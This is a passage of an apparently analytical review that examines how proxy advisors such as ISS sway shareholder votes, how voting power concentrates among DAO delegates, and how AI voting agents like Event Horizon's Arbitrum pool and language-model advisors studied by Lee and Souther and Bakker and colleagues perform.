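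Malenko and Shen's estimate is the better one for say-on-pay votes because it doesn't require guessing how institutions would vote without ISS. For ordinary director elections, around 10% seems more likely. Larcker and Tayan (2024) are more cautious, writing that the degree of influence "is not established".

Lux and colleagues overstate the evidence that ISS's advice changes how institutions vote. They cite Brav and colleagues' finding that ISS's opposition to management was associated with a 51-point drop in support among institutions, and they call retail investors a natural control group that shows the advice itself caused the drop. But a retail investor who never studies a pay package won't react to a bad one, so her steady support for management doesn't show what a careful institution would have done without ISS.

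### How many investors follow almost automatically

*Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) followed US mutual funds for five years and found that over a quarter relied almost entirely on ISS, while many of the others often disagreed with it, particularly on contentious votes. Funds with more to gain from research, or lower costs of doing it, relied on ISS less.

The law professor Paul Rose later counted robo-voters among institutions rather than funds in the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*. Lux and colleagues report that he found 114 institutions, with $5 trillion in assets, that voted with ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. Around 95% of ballot items are routine, and nearly everyone votes the same way on them. Disagreeing on 0.5% of all items could therefore mean disagreeing on a tenth of the contested 5%, so these institutions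 followed their advisor on at least about nine in ten contested items.

The largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Lux and colleagues cite a study which found that when management and ISS disagreed on an item, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time, and these three managers did so even more often.

Until recently researchers knew little about how institutions other than mutual funds voted, because only mutual funds had to publish their votes. Since 2023 hedge funds, banks, pension funds and private wealth managers have had to disclose how they vote on executive pay. In 2025 they voted shares worth about $22 trillion, more than twice the $9 trillion that mutual funds voted. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) found that only 44% of these managers vote on pay, and a third have a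 stated policy of never voting.

When small managers in this group do vote, they tend to support management. Among the private wealth managers that voted, 63% practically always did so. Small mutual funds, which have to vote, were much more likely than other small institutions to vote in line with ISS at 99% or more of their companies. On the most disputed pay packages, the other small institutions were 15 to 27 points more favorable to management than small mutual funds.

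Both groups save themselves the work, but one follows ISS by default and the other follows the board. Findings about mutual funds therefore overstate how widely institutions follow ISS. Malenko and Shen's estimate avoids this problem because it uses the total vote.

### Custom policies

If most clients of ISS and Glass Lewis wrote their own voting rules, they would not simply be copying the advisors. Hu and colleagues obtained Glass Lewis's internal records for 333 institutions and about 25,000 funds from 2011 to 2017, and found that about 80% of the funds received recommendations based on a custom policy. ISS said that custom policies governed about 86% of the shares it processed for clients in 2022.

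Hu and colleagues could not see the custom recommendations, so they compared them with the benchmark indirectly. Glass Lewis's platform fills in each ballot with the recommended votes and submits it on a set date unless the fund intervenes, so a ballot cast on that date is probably an unchanged copy of the recommendations. Of these ballots, 95.4% from funds on the benchmark policy matched the benchmark on every item, compared with 74.5% from funds with custom policies. For custom policies, the share fell to 58.6% at meetings with an environmental or social proposal.

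These results undermine the common assumption that funds departing from the benchmark have done their own research. Some funds wrote a policy once and then let the platform apply it. Funds on ready-made policies, such as Glass Lewis's Catholic or public-pension policies, often departed from the benchmark but still submitted most of their ballots automatically. A count like Rose's misses these robo-voters because it identifies robo-voting by votes that match the benchmark.

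However, staff at funds with custom policies still stepped in, and did so more often at contentious meetings than at quiet ones. This difference was larger than it was for benchmark clients. Hu and colleagues argue that these funds use the policy for routine items so that staff can concentrate on difficult ones. They warn that banning automatic submission could backfire by spreading staff attention across thousands of uncontroversial items.

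The 74.5% figure also understates how closely custom advice follows the benchmark, because a ballot counts as different if even one item differs. If every ballot had ten items and the custom policy changed one item on a quarter of the ballots, the recommendations would still agree on 97.5% of items. Institutions that Glass Lewis classes as having low-level customization made only a few changes to the benchmark, and their automatic ballots matched it 80% to 90% of the time.

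ISS could move a quarter of the votes on pay even if most of the shares it handles follow custom policies. Some of those policies may keep the benchmark's rules on pay and change only the rules on, say, climate. ISS's analysts also do the research for clients with custom policies. In Malenko and Shen's study, a company just below the cutoff received an in-depth review, and any fault the analysts found could have reached custom clients as well as benchmark ones. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, custom policies give clients much less independence from ISS on questions of fact than on questions of value.

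### Pay plans that change before the vote

Advisors also influence what companies put on the ballot. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) examined companies facing their first mandatory say-on-pay votes. Many had changed their pay plans before the vote in ways that matched the advisors' known preferences, apparently to avoid a negative recommendation. Share prices fell on average when companies announced these changes, which suggests investors thought the plans had become worse. *Proxy Advisory Firms: Empirical Evidence and the Case for Reform* (Copland, Larcker and Tayan, 2018) reports that companies make governance decisions to win the advisors' approval, particularly when designing company-wide plans for paying staff in shares.

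The cutoff method can't detect this because companies on both sides of the cutoff had the same reason to please ISS, and Malenko and Shen found no difference between their pay packages. The 25 points therefore leave out any influence ISS had before the vote. If every company adopted ISS's preferred plan in advance, ISS's influence would be at its greatest, but it would oppose nothing, so there would be no gap in support to measure.

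Companies take such trouble because strong opposition hurts them even when the pay package passes. Of the 256 pay packages that ISS opposed in Malenko and Shen's sample, only 29 failed to win a majority. But investors and boards commonly treat opposition above 20% as a sign of serious discontent, and a 25-point swing is enough by itself to exceed that level. Malenko and Shen cite a finding that 55% of the companies ISS opposed in 2011 changed their pay policies afterwards.

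Under its guidelines, ISS may also recommend votes against the directors responsible if shareholder support falls below 70% and the company does not respond adequately. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* (Dey, Starkweather and White, 2024) studied companies near a threshold that triggers such a review. Companies that came under review quickly began to talk to their shareholders more, and shareholders seemed to value it. So the pressure can do some good, at least when ISS asks for something as general as listening to investors. It is riskier when ISS favors a particular pay design, because a mistake in its policy then spreads to many companies.

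### The 2026 season

JPMorgan and Wells Fargo adopted their own voting systems early in 2026, so the votes that followed offer the first evidence of whether ISS is losing influence. Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026) compares S&P 500 votes in the first half of the year with earlier seasons, using the gap in average support between proposals that ISS backed and those it opposed.

| Type of vote | Gap in 2025 | Gap in 2026 | Change in ISS's recommendations |
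|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 26 points | 28 points | Opposed 8.3%, down from 9.2% |
| Uncontested directors | 13.3 points | 12.6 points | Opposed 3.0%, up from 2.5% |
| Governance proposals by shareholders | 35 points | 23 points | Backed 66%, up from 55% |
| Social proposals by shareholders | 18 points | 24 points | Backed 13%, down from 15% |

Teneo concludes that ISS's influence has not waned. But its figures are correlations and have all the problems of the raw gaps above. Teneo also advises companies on governance and investor relations, so it has a commercial interest in clients taking ISS seriously.

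The say-on-pay change is too small to mean much. ISS opposed at most about 40 pay packages. If support for them varies as much between companies as it did in Malenko and Shen's sample, the average could easily shift by two or three points by chance. The gap was 33 points in 2023, so 2026 was not unusual. The gap for environmental proposals reached 30 points, but ISS backed only two of them.

The 12-point drop for governance proposals is much larger, but it may not reflect a loss of influence either. The number of proposals asking for an independent board chair rose from 19 to 61. ISS usually backs over a third of these, and none has won a majority in recent years. ISS also backed 84% of the other governance proposals, up from 56%, including some that Teneo considers further from mainstream investors' views. When an advisor endorses more unpopular proposals, average support for its endorsements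 will fall even if the same investors still follow it.

The 2026 figures can rule out a collapse but little else. The lack of a collapse isn't surprising, because JPMorgan's departure would reduce ISS's following share only to the extent that JPMorgan used to follow ISS, and large managers mostly did not.

### What carries over to AI voting advisors

The evidence on which investors follow proxy advisors probably also applies to an AI voting advisor, which would appeal to the same investors with small stakes. Retail investors barely react to ISS's recommendations, mainly because they don't receive them. But anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot how to vote, so retail investors could follow an AI advisor too.

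Proxy advisors' clients with different custom policies still depended on the same analysts. This gives some support to the worry that personalized AI advice would differ in values but rely on the same facts.

The 25% figure does not apply to an asset manager's in-house AI tool, because it describes one advisor that many institutions used and that offered them some legal protection. When the SEC adopted its best-interests rule in 2003, it said an investment adviser could show its vote was free of conflicts by following a predetermined policy based on an independent third party's recommendations. An in-house tool is not a third party, so staff might check its output more carefully than they checked ISS's. They might also trust it more, because it applies the firm's own rules.

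Competition may also restrain an AI advisor less than it restrains ISS. Choi and colleagues point out that ISS surveys investors every year and would lose clients if its advice moved far from their views, though it also has a conflicting incentive because it sells consulting to the companies it evaluates. A firm that rents a general-purpose model probably chose it for coding or document work, and is unlikely to switch models over poor advice on director elections.

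The influence of AI advisors will be harder for outsiders to measure than that of proxy advisors such as ISS. ISS no longer shares its recommendations with researchers, but Iliev and Lowry could still use a reconstruction based on how its known followers voted. In years when both were available, the reconstruction matched the actual recommendations 99.6% of the time. This method works because many clients receive the same benchmark advice and researchers know who those clients are. If thirty managers each run a private tool on the same model, their votes will look like thirty separate decisions.

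The companies that supply the models and tools could measure this influence much more easily. When an update changes a model's recommendation on a borderline pay package, some clients will still be using the old version. Comparing the two groups' votes would show how closely clients follow the model, much as ISS's cutoff did, as long as clients don't choose when to update based on how they want to vote.

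## How voting power gathers in DAO delegates

A DAO delegate holds votes, while a proxy advisor such as ISS influences votes that belong to its clients. Anyone can look up a delegate's total on the blockchain, so concentration is much easier to measure in DAOs than among shareholders, although the blockchain shows only addresses and not which people or programs control them.

### How a holder delegates

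Suppose a woman owns 200 UNI, the governance tokens of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. She opens Tally, a website where many DAOs list their delegates, and connects her wallet. By default, the site lists the delegates with the most votes first. She picks one and signs a transaction, and Uniswap's contract adds 200 votes to that delegate's total. If she buys 100 more tokens next year, their votes automatically go to the same delegate.

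A Uniswap token holder can't divide the tokens at a single address among several delegates. Large delegates also have more say over what reaches the ballot, since only an address with enough votes can submit a formal proposal.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the smallest number of voters who together hold a majority, which researchers call the Nakamoto coefficient. If one delegate in a DAO has 40% of the votes, two have 20% each and twenty have 1% each, the coefficient is two, because the largest delegate and either of the next two hold 60% between them.

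The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average gap between all pairs of voters' shares, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if everyone has the same share and approaches 1 if one voter out of many has everything. The imaginary DAO has a Gini coefficient of 0.69. If 1,000 people with almost no tokens joined, the coefficient would rise to 0.99, even though the same two delegates could still decide every vote. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on how many tiny accounts researchers include.

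The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use for markets, is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the imaginary DAO, H = 0.40² + 2 × 0.20² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.242, which is the chance that two votes drawn at random belong to the same delegate. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of holders, meaning the number of equally large holders that would produce the same index. The DAO has 23 voters, but its effective number of holders is about 4.1. Tiny accounts barely change this number.

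### How concentrated DAOs are

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, used blockchain records up to June 2025 to measure concentration at five DAOs: Uniswap, the lending platforms Aave and Compound, the naming service ENS, and the much smaller Nouns. The Gini coefficient for token holdings was above 0.99 at every DAO except Nouns, where it was 0.75. A figure near 1 is almost unavoidable when a DAO has tens of thousands of tiny accounts.

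The fewest-voters measure, the smallest number of delegates who together hold half the delegated votes, is more informative. It was 16 at Uniswap, 13 at Compound and 1 at ENS. The ENS figure is odd because the top three delegates there had broadly similar numbers of accounts behind them, between about 4,200 and 6,600 each. One very large holder may account for it.

Messias and Ide conclude that delegation amplifies the inequality in token ownership. This was true at Compound, where it took 19 addresses to reach half the tokens but only 13 delegates to reach half the delegated votes. Delegated votes were less concentrated than tokens at Uniswap, where at most eight addresses held half the tokens but it took 16 delegates to reach half the delegated votes.

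Part of the reason is that many of the largest holders are not ordinary investors. In *Who to regulate?*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues used data from late 2022 and May 2023 to try to identify the main holders and voters at Aave, Uniswap, the lending platform MakerDAO and a currency project called Ampleforth. The 100 largest addresses held more than 80% of the tokens in each case, but addresses linked to Uniswap itself held 43% of all UNI in October 2022. Those tokens could belong to its treasury, founders or developers. Cryptocurrency exchanges held 16% of Aave's tokens and 19% of Ampleforth's, some perhaps on behalf of customers. Treasury tokens are generally not used to vote, so ownership figures can overstate how concentrated the voting is.

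Born and colleagues also measured how many tokens their owners had delegated, and how much of that power the leading voters held:

| | Tokens delegated | Leading voters counted | Their share of delegated votes | Their share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampleforth | 5.0% | 20 | 96% | 4.8% |
| MakerDAO | 14.8% | 10 | 66% | 9.8% |
| Uniswap | 27.3% | 18 | 52% | 14.3% |

At Uniswap, 18 voters with about a seventh of the tokens had a majority of the delegated votes because nearly three quarters of the tokens carried no votes. Most of the leading voters were delegates. Uniswap's top delegate was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which voted on behalf of 100 other accounts in December 2022 and 125 five months later. Born and colleagues searched forums and social media by hand but could not identify 37% of the leading voters in their first period or 46% in the second.

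Votes cast are even more concentrated. An earlier study (Messias et al., 2024) found that on Compound an average of 2.84 voters were enough for half the votes on a proposal. On the fewest-voters measure, Compound's figures are therefore 19 addresses for tokens, 13 delegates for delegated votes, and about three voters for votes cast. The studies cover different periods, which may explain some of the difference. The figure for votes cast matters most for a proposal's result, because absent voters affect the result only through the quorum.

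These figures show who could decide a vote. On Compound, the average proposal wins 88.6% of the votes, so the three largest voters usually agree with nearly everyone else. Earlier research found that holders with enough votes to change an outcome rarely use them.

### Rankings, authors and ballot order

Messias and Ide partly blame the default order of Tally's delegate list for the concentration of voting power. A new token holder sees the largest delegates first and picks one of them, which helps keep that delegate at the top. This is plausible, but they did not test the effect of the order itself, and a famous delegate would attract more tokens than an obscure one even from a shuffled list. Tally already offers a random order as an option, so it could measure the effect by showing that order to half of its new visitors.

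Of the 49,635 Uniswap delegations that Messias and Ide mapped, 45,664 came from holders who had delegated to themselves, so most delegates had exactly one supporter. The number of accounts behind each delegate was therefore nearly equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.08, which Messias and Ide take as a sign of broad support. Among delegates with more than one supporter, the coefficient was 0.71.

Messias and Ide also conclude that holders often choose delegates who do not share their priorities. They collected posts from 14 DAO forums, linked 391 posters to blockchain addresses and used language models to extract the topics each person cared about. The posters fell into five groups, including one concerned with treasury spending and another with ENS's operations. These groups show that active members want different things, but not how often a delegate votes against a supporter's wishes. Forum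 posters are also a poor sample of holders who pick the first delegate on a list.

Voters may also follow cues on the ballot. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) covers 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023 on Snapshot, a platform for voting off the blockchain. Snapshot's standard ballot shows who wrote the proposal, how each person has voted so far and the running total. An option the proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option the author did not choose. The difference was 27.1 points for options that approved the proposal and 7.7 points for the option listed first.

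The author's own tokens explain about a third of the author effect. Where both the author and other people voted, leaving out the author's votes reduced the gap from 45.6 points to 29.7. In the largest financial DAOs the overall gap was between 27 and 33 points. Balietti and colleagues describe these results as associations. An author who has gauged opinion on the forum may propose something popular and then vote for it, so support would be high even if nobody followed the author. Still, the results fit what the earlier studies found among shareholders, where many investors follow ISS or the board on questions they have not studied. In a DAO, a proposal's author can set the agenda, as a board does, and also show everyone a preferred vote, as an advisor does.

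### What delegates contribute

Without delegates, many DAOs would struggle to pass proposals. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens and a quorum of 4%. To reach quorum, it would need votes from 20,000 people with 200 tokens each, or from two delegates with 2 million each. Few small holders vote, so quorum is much easier to reach with the two delegates.

Delegates can also act quickly. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's failure caused USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, to fall to 87 cents. MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of it. According to Born and colleagues, its voters approved emergency limits within 48 hours. That would have been hard if thousands of occasional voters had first needed to read the proposal.

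There is less evidence on whether delegates make better decisions. Messias and Ide cite a study of Uniswap by Bongaerts and co-authors, which found that delegates with successful past proposals tended to receive more tokens. Holders may be rewarding competence or just choosing people who back popular ideas. Another study they cite, by Fang and co-authors, found that people took part more once others delegated to them, but also tended to join the majority. That tendency matters for the quality of decisions because a delegate who copies the majority adds votes but no independent judgment.

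### Event Horizon's agents on Arbitrum

In September 2024 Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, tried to give small holders more power. It delegated 7 million of its treasury's ARB tokens for one year to a voting pool run by a project called Event Horizon. Anyone who passed a check could join and help decide how the pool voted. A separate group held the tokens and could veto the pool's votes.

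Event Horizon wrote in its midterm report that it had expected a few thousand voters but had averaged 10 to 15 per proposal over the first six months. It concluded that voting was still too much work, even for people with extra voting power, and introduced AI agents. Users answered a few questions in under two minutes, and the agent then voted on their behalf. The pool grew from about 10 voters to 150 in two weeks.

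Event Horizon copies each new proposal from the DAO to its own voting page. A language model receives the proposal, supporting material such as the forum discussion, and a description of the user's personality and saved requests. The model chooses for, against or abstain and writes a rationale. The user can preview and override the choice, but if she does nothing, the model votes for her. The internal vote closes 24 hours before the DAO's vote, and Event Horizon then casts the pool's entire voting power for the winning option.

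According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, the agents share the same model weights and store of documents, and differ only in the user's description and saved requests. In a later proposal, Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, the project called "lack of differentiation" one of the greatest limits of such agents and said prompts alone produced only subtle differences.

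But they do not all vote alike. In October 2025, 229 votes in the pool favored a change to how a council's pay was set, 123 opposed it and 32 abstained, according to Goverland, a service that tracks DAO votes. The user's description seems to make a real difference on questions like this, but the pool's winner-take-all rule removes that difference from the final count. If the pool had still held 7 million votes, the rule would have turned a net lead of about 1.9 million into one of 7 million.

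The rule also undermines one of Event Horizon's selling points. According to the midterm report, each user represented about 43,000 ARB, which would make her roughly the 65th largest voter in the DAO. But if other users in the pool outvote her, all 7 million votes go against her.

### Why Arbitrum took most of the votes back

By May 2025 the pool was Arbitrum's 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the treasury's tokens. L2BEAT, a research group and Arbitrum delegate, had supported the original experiment. In L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, it pointed out that the DAO had never approved a switch to AI voting. It offered three choices: keep the 7 million votes, reduce them to 100,000, or end the program.

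Many delegates liked the technology but objected to the change of purpose. One of them, SEEDGov, asked who controlled the agents, since the pool now had 187 agents but only 18 people had voted in December. Event Horizon had reported that someone recently posed as several users. To reduce the risk, it had offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it.

The strongest argument for leaving the 7 million votes in place was that they helped proposals reach quorum. Arbitrum was about to vote on lowering the quorum for its most important decisions from 5% to 4.5%, and one delegate calculated that losing the pool's votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. He eventually supported the cut, after deciding that the two problems were separate. His first argument shows how an AI delegate can become hard to remove even when few people value its judgment.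 A quorum is supposed to show that enough holders took part, but the contract counts 7 million votes from one pool the same as 7 million from thousands of people.

The DAO chose the reduction in June 2025, and the group holding the tokens began returning 6.9 million to the treasury, according to an update in the thread on L2BEAT's proposal. The pool had also voted for the reduction. Event Horizon reported in the same thread that 189 votes favored it, 25 favored no change and 3 favored removing everything. The agents read the forum discussion, where Event Horizon's team had already said it supported L2BEAT's proposal, so the result doesn't prove that they were impartial about their own power.

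Event Horizon's larger plan was to train models on the voting records and reasoning of leading delegates. It argued that this would preserve their expertise if they left and let the DAO test a proposal on simulated delegates before voting. L2BEAT had asked for this feature. Simulated delegates could make agents differ more from one another, but if many holders chose the same simulated delegate, one person's judgment would influence more votes than her tokens and supporters ever gave her.

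Several members of the forum opposed depending on one supplier. A developer from x23.ai pointed out that Optimism, a competing network, had selected several teams, including his own, to build AI delegates. Event Horizon replied that other teams were free to start their own programs. When someone proposed a separate scheme in *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, Event Horizon answered that its own product already had nearly all of the proposed features.

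The pool continued at a smaller scale. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) records an internal vote on council candidates that ended on December 3, 2025. The leading candidate of six had 39.5% of the votes, which would be enough to direct the whole pool under the usual rule. Event Horizon lists seven DAOs it supports, including Uniswap, Compound and Optimism, so a fault in its model could affect votes in several organizations at once.

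### AI delegates on Polkadot and NEAR

*Cybergov V0* describes an AI delegate that developer Karim Jedda built on Polkadot, another blockchain network. The delegate takes no instructions from individual holders. Three language models evaluate each proposal, and the system combines their answers into one vote. Jedda planned to give the models different interests and starting assumptions. Anyone can suggest changes to the prompts or ask for a new vote. The system abstains if a proposal depends heavily on outside links, because the linked pages could change after the vote.

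Jedda put more work into transparency than Event Horizon did. The models run on public servers, and the system publishes their inputs, outputs and reasons. It also records a digital fingerprint of these files on the blockchain with each vote. Jedda acknowledges that he could still forge the inputs, but says other people could detect it. He hoped that three models, each right more than half the time, would do better together than any one of them. That requires their mistakes to be reasonably independent, but all three read text that another language model has already processed, so an omission at that stage would affect all three.

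The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, delegated votes to the system, which then began voting. Karim had called the system a social experiment in his application, *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*. A second AI agent, GoverNoun, also applied to the foundation's program, according to Internoun's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*. The foundation supplies the votes in this program, so it can decide on its own how much power AI delegates receive, whereas Arbitrum's pool depended on a vote of the whole DAO.

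NEAR, a blockchain network with a voting body called House of Stake, has more ambitious plans. *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* describes "digital twins", AI agents that would vote for holders. A holder would choose a type of delegate and adapt it with private memory and her own documents. She could let it act freely on some issues, vote on others herself, and rate its votes afterward so that it learned from her reactions. The draft names Event Horizon as one possible source of the technology, so NEAR's holders could end up with agents from the same supplier as Arbitrum's.

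Laing, in *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, also describes an AI manager that would appoint and remove committee members. He stresses that it would choose the decision-makers but not make the decisions itself. But whoever picks a committee can influence everything it later decides. These are still plans, with no votes behind them so far. In its 2026 update, House of Stake describes itself as still early and puts its budget first.

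Shreves writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the first AI tools for DAOs largely collapsed, with several projects shutting down, stalling or losing their funding. Event Horizon lost most of its votes on Arbitrum but was still running its pool six months later. Its agents directed real votes, unlike research systems such as *DAO-AI* (2025), which analyze proposals to evaluate how AI agents would decide them.

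### A majority that the blockchain does not show

Event Horizon's pool voted from a known address under its own name, so Arbitrum could see how much power it had and take most of it away. When delegates use AI advice privately, there is no similar way to see how much influence it has.

Suppose ten delegates each hold 10% of a DAO's votes. The Herfindahl index is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10, so the effective number of holders is 10. A majority requires at least six delegates. By these measures, the DAO is as decentralized as it can be with ten delegates.

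Now suppose that six of the delegates, without telling anyone, each ask the same AI model how to vote and follow its answer. For the purpose of deciding votes, they act as one holder with 60%:

H = 0.60² + 4 × 0.10² = 0.40

The effective number falls to 2.5, and one source controls a majority of the votes. The blockchain still shows ten addresses with 10% each, so anyone who calculates the index from public data still gets 10.

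Going from five followers to six lowers the effective number only from 3.3 to 2.5, but it takes the model from exactly half the votes, which can't pass anything alone, to a majority that can pass everything. The effective number is useful for comparing DAOs, but it doesn't show when a source crosses 50%. The fewest-voters measure shows this because it drops to one when a single source has a majority.

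The model's influence also depends on how often the delegates depart from its advice. If two of the six study contentious proposals themselves, the model's advice determines only 40% of the vote on those proposals, and the effective number rises to about 4.5. At least two other delegates must then vote the same way for the model's advice to prevail. Staff overrides at an asset manager have the same effect.

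An investigator could not easily expose the six delegates from their voting records, since independent delegates also agree on most proposals. The investigator would have to focus on the few disputed proposals.

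## How AI advisors reach a recommendation, and how good it is

Whether an AI model's voting advice is good depends on what the voter wants from it. A pension fund may want a model that applies its voting policy correctly. An investor who cares only about money wants the result that makes the company worth more. A small token holder might settle for a model that votes as the rest of the DAO would. The same proposal can deserve support under one of these aims and opposition under another.

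Researchers have built and tested a system for each aim. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) asked a language model to apply ISS's published voting guidelines. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) trained prediction models to pick the result that would raise the share price. In *DAO-AI*, Agostino Capponi and co-authors built an agent that chooses an option in DAO votes, then measured how often its choice matched the actual result.

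| | Applying ISS's policy | Maximizing company value | Voting in a DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Proposal, both sides' arguments, ISS guideline | Sponsor, topic, data about the company | Proposal, votes so far, forum posts, past proposals, market data |
| Model | Llama 3.3 | Three kinds of prediction model, combined | gpt-4o-mini |
| Output | For or against | For or against | One option, with reasons |
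| Tested on | 4,566 shareholder proposals, 2009–2021 | 2,053 fairly close votes, 2020–2024 | 3,383 proposals at eight DAOs |
| Compared with | ISS's recommendations | Share prices around the vote | Results of the votes |

### Applying a written policy

Lee and Souther used Llama 3.3, a language model Meta released in December 2024 that anyone can download. For each shareholder proposal, they gave the model the text, the sponsor's argument, the board's reply and the matching ISS guideline. They told it to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm and answer "For" or "Against" without explanation. With their settings, the same prompt always produces the same answer.

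One example is a proposal at the healthcare company Abbott Laboratories for senior executives to keep at least 75% of the shares they receive as pay until retirement age. ISS decided such proposals case by case, based partly on whether the company already had a rigorous ownership rule, which for a chief executive meant shares worth at least ten times base salary. Abbott's board replied that its chief executive had to own 175,000 shares. The model needs the share price and the salary to tell whether that is enough, but the prompt contains neither. An ISS analyst could look them up, but the model has to guess or rely on its training, and it gives no reasons, so readers can't tell which it did. On the 121 proposals of this type, it matched ISS 49.6% of the time.

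Across all topics, the model matched ISS on 75.0% of proposals with the guidelines and 71.7% without them. Lee and Souther conclude that the guidelines significantly improve agreement. However, the two figures cover different sets of proposals. The 71.7% includes 619 proposals that had no matching guideline, and on those the model matched ISS only 42.8% of the time. Without them, the calculation is

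3,719 matches − 265 matches = 3,454 of 4,566 proposals, or 75.6%.

So on the same proposals, the model agreed with ISS slightly more often when it did not have the guidelines.

Neither figure is impressive, because ISS backed 80.3% of these proposals. An advisor that always recommended voting "For" would have matched ISS more often than the model did. Overall agreement mostly reflects whether an advisor leans the same way as ISS. A fairer test averages the agreement rate on proposals ISS backed with the rate on those it opposed. Always recommending "For" scores 50% on this test, as would flipping a coin, on average.

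| Same 4,566 proposals | Overall match | When ISS was for | When ISS was against | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "For" | 80.3% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama without guidelines | 75.6% | 89.6% | 18.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama with guidelines | 75.0% | 85.3% | 33.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 with guidelines | 66.3% | 70.4% | 49.6% | 60.0% |

By this fairer measure, the guidelines did help, because they led the model to oppose more of the proposals that ISS opposed. Lee and Souther rate Qwen3-Next, a newer model from Alibaba, below Llama because its overall agreement with ISS is lower, but its average on this measure is slightly higher. The guidelines mattered far more for Qwen3-Next, which opposed 92% of proposals without them and matched ISS only 32% of the time.

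ISS itself may have caused some of the disagreement. The share of ISS guidelines applying to these proposals that called for a case-by-case decision rose from about 15% in 2010 to about 45% in 2021. Even where the guideline was to vote for a type of proposal without exceptions, ISS opposed 23% of the proposals, nearly all of them in 2010 to 2012. Lee and Souther think ISS contradicted its stated policy here, though they may have matched some proposals to the wrong guideline. If ISS did depart from its policy, a model that applied the policy perfectly would be marked wrong on those proposals.

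Lee and Souther also checked whether the model might be repeating ISS's recommendations from its training data instead of basing its own on the text it was given. This kind of repetition seems unlikely, because ISS sells its recommendations privately and the model's agreement with ISS barely changed when they removed company names from the text.

The model's recommendations add a little to ISS's as a predictor of shareholder support, but the results do not show that it predicts votes better than ISS does. Among proposals that ISS backed, average support was 40.2% when the model was also in favor and 33.9% when it was not. Most of this gap reflects the topic of the proposal. After controlling for topic, company and year, a favorable recommendation from the model was associated with 1.3 points more support, compared with 19.6 points for one from ISS. The comparison favors ISS because many shareholders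 follow its advice, while none of them saw the model's.

ISS opposed a proposal that the model backed in 19.9% of cases at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, compared with 12.3% at other companies. With similar controls, the pattern disappeared for Glass Lewis. Companies may use consultants to influence the advice, but Lee and Souther write in a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) that they cannot establish that consultants buy favorable recommendations. The disclosures rarely name the consultant, and companies that hire one may differ in other ways or explain their position better.

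The model's support for an environmental or social proposal also predicted more serious incidents at the company over roughly the next year, while ISS's support did not. But Meta released the model after the incidents had happened, so it may have learned about them in training, which weakens this as evidence of foresight. Lee and Souther told it to use only earlier information, but a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned. They report results with company names removed only for the model's agreement with ISS, not for its prediction of incidents.

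These results cover only shareholder proposals, 98% of which management opposed. Lee and Souther left out director elections and pay votes, partly because those need data beyond the two sides' statements. A fund that wanted an AI system to apply its whole voting policy would therefore learn little from this study about how the system would handle most of its ballot.

### Predicting which result would raise the share price

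The system that Bakker and colleagues built used prediction models, not a chatbot, to make recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 only sorted each proposal into one of seven topics, such as compensation or ESG (environmental, social and governance issues). The prediction models then used the topic, whether management or a shareholder had sponsored the proposal, and data about the company such as its size, profits, debt and sustainability scores, but not the proposal's text. Two shareholder proposals on ESG at the same meeting would therefore get the same recommendation, even if one was much better thought out than the other.

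The system's objective is the highest abnormal return over the three days around the vote. An abnormal return is the part of a share price change that general market movements do not explain. The researchers trained one set of models on proposals that passed and another on proposals that failed. For a new proposal, each set makes a prediction, for example:

predicted abnormal return if the proposal passes: +0.4%

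predicted abnormal return if it fails: −0.2%

The system would recommend voting for this proposal because the first number is higher. The numbers are counterfactual predictions, so at most one of them describes what will happen. Nobody can observe how the share price would have moved after the other result, so the researchers had to test the advice on average across many votes.

The test covered only votes that ended within 20 percentage points of a majority, and focused on narrower bands, because share prices move little when everyone expects the result. Close votes also provide something like an experiment, much as ISS's cutoff did for Malenko and Shen. If chance determines whether a proposal gets 49% or 51%, it also determines whether the result matches the system's advice, so a difference in returns should come from the result itself.

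Returns were higher when the result of a vote matched the AI's advice. The gap was 0.47 percentage points among all 2,053 votes, and 1.51 points among the 181 that ended within 2.5 points of a majority. It averaged about 1 point across six versions of the test, or $100 million at a company worth $10 billion. Most of the gap came from losses after results that went against the advice. Returns were not higher when the result matched ISS's or Glass Lewis's recommendation.

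The finding is valid only if luck decides close votes. Balietti and colleagues cite earlier research showing that management wins close corporate votes far more often than chance would predict. Bakker and colleagues tested for this and found no unusual jump in the number of votes with just over 50% support. But their graph appears to combine management and shareholder proposals. If management pushes its own proposals just over 50% and shareholders' proposals just under it, the effects could cancel out.

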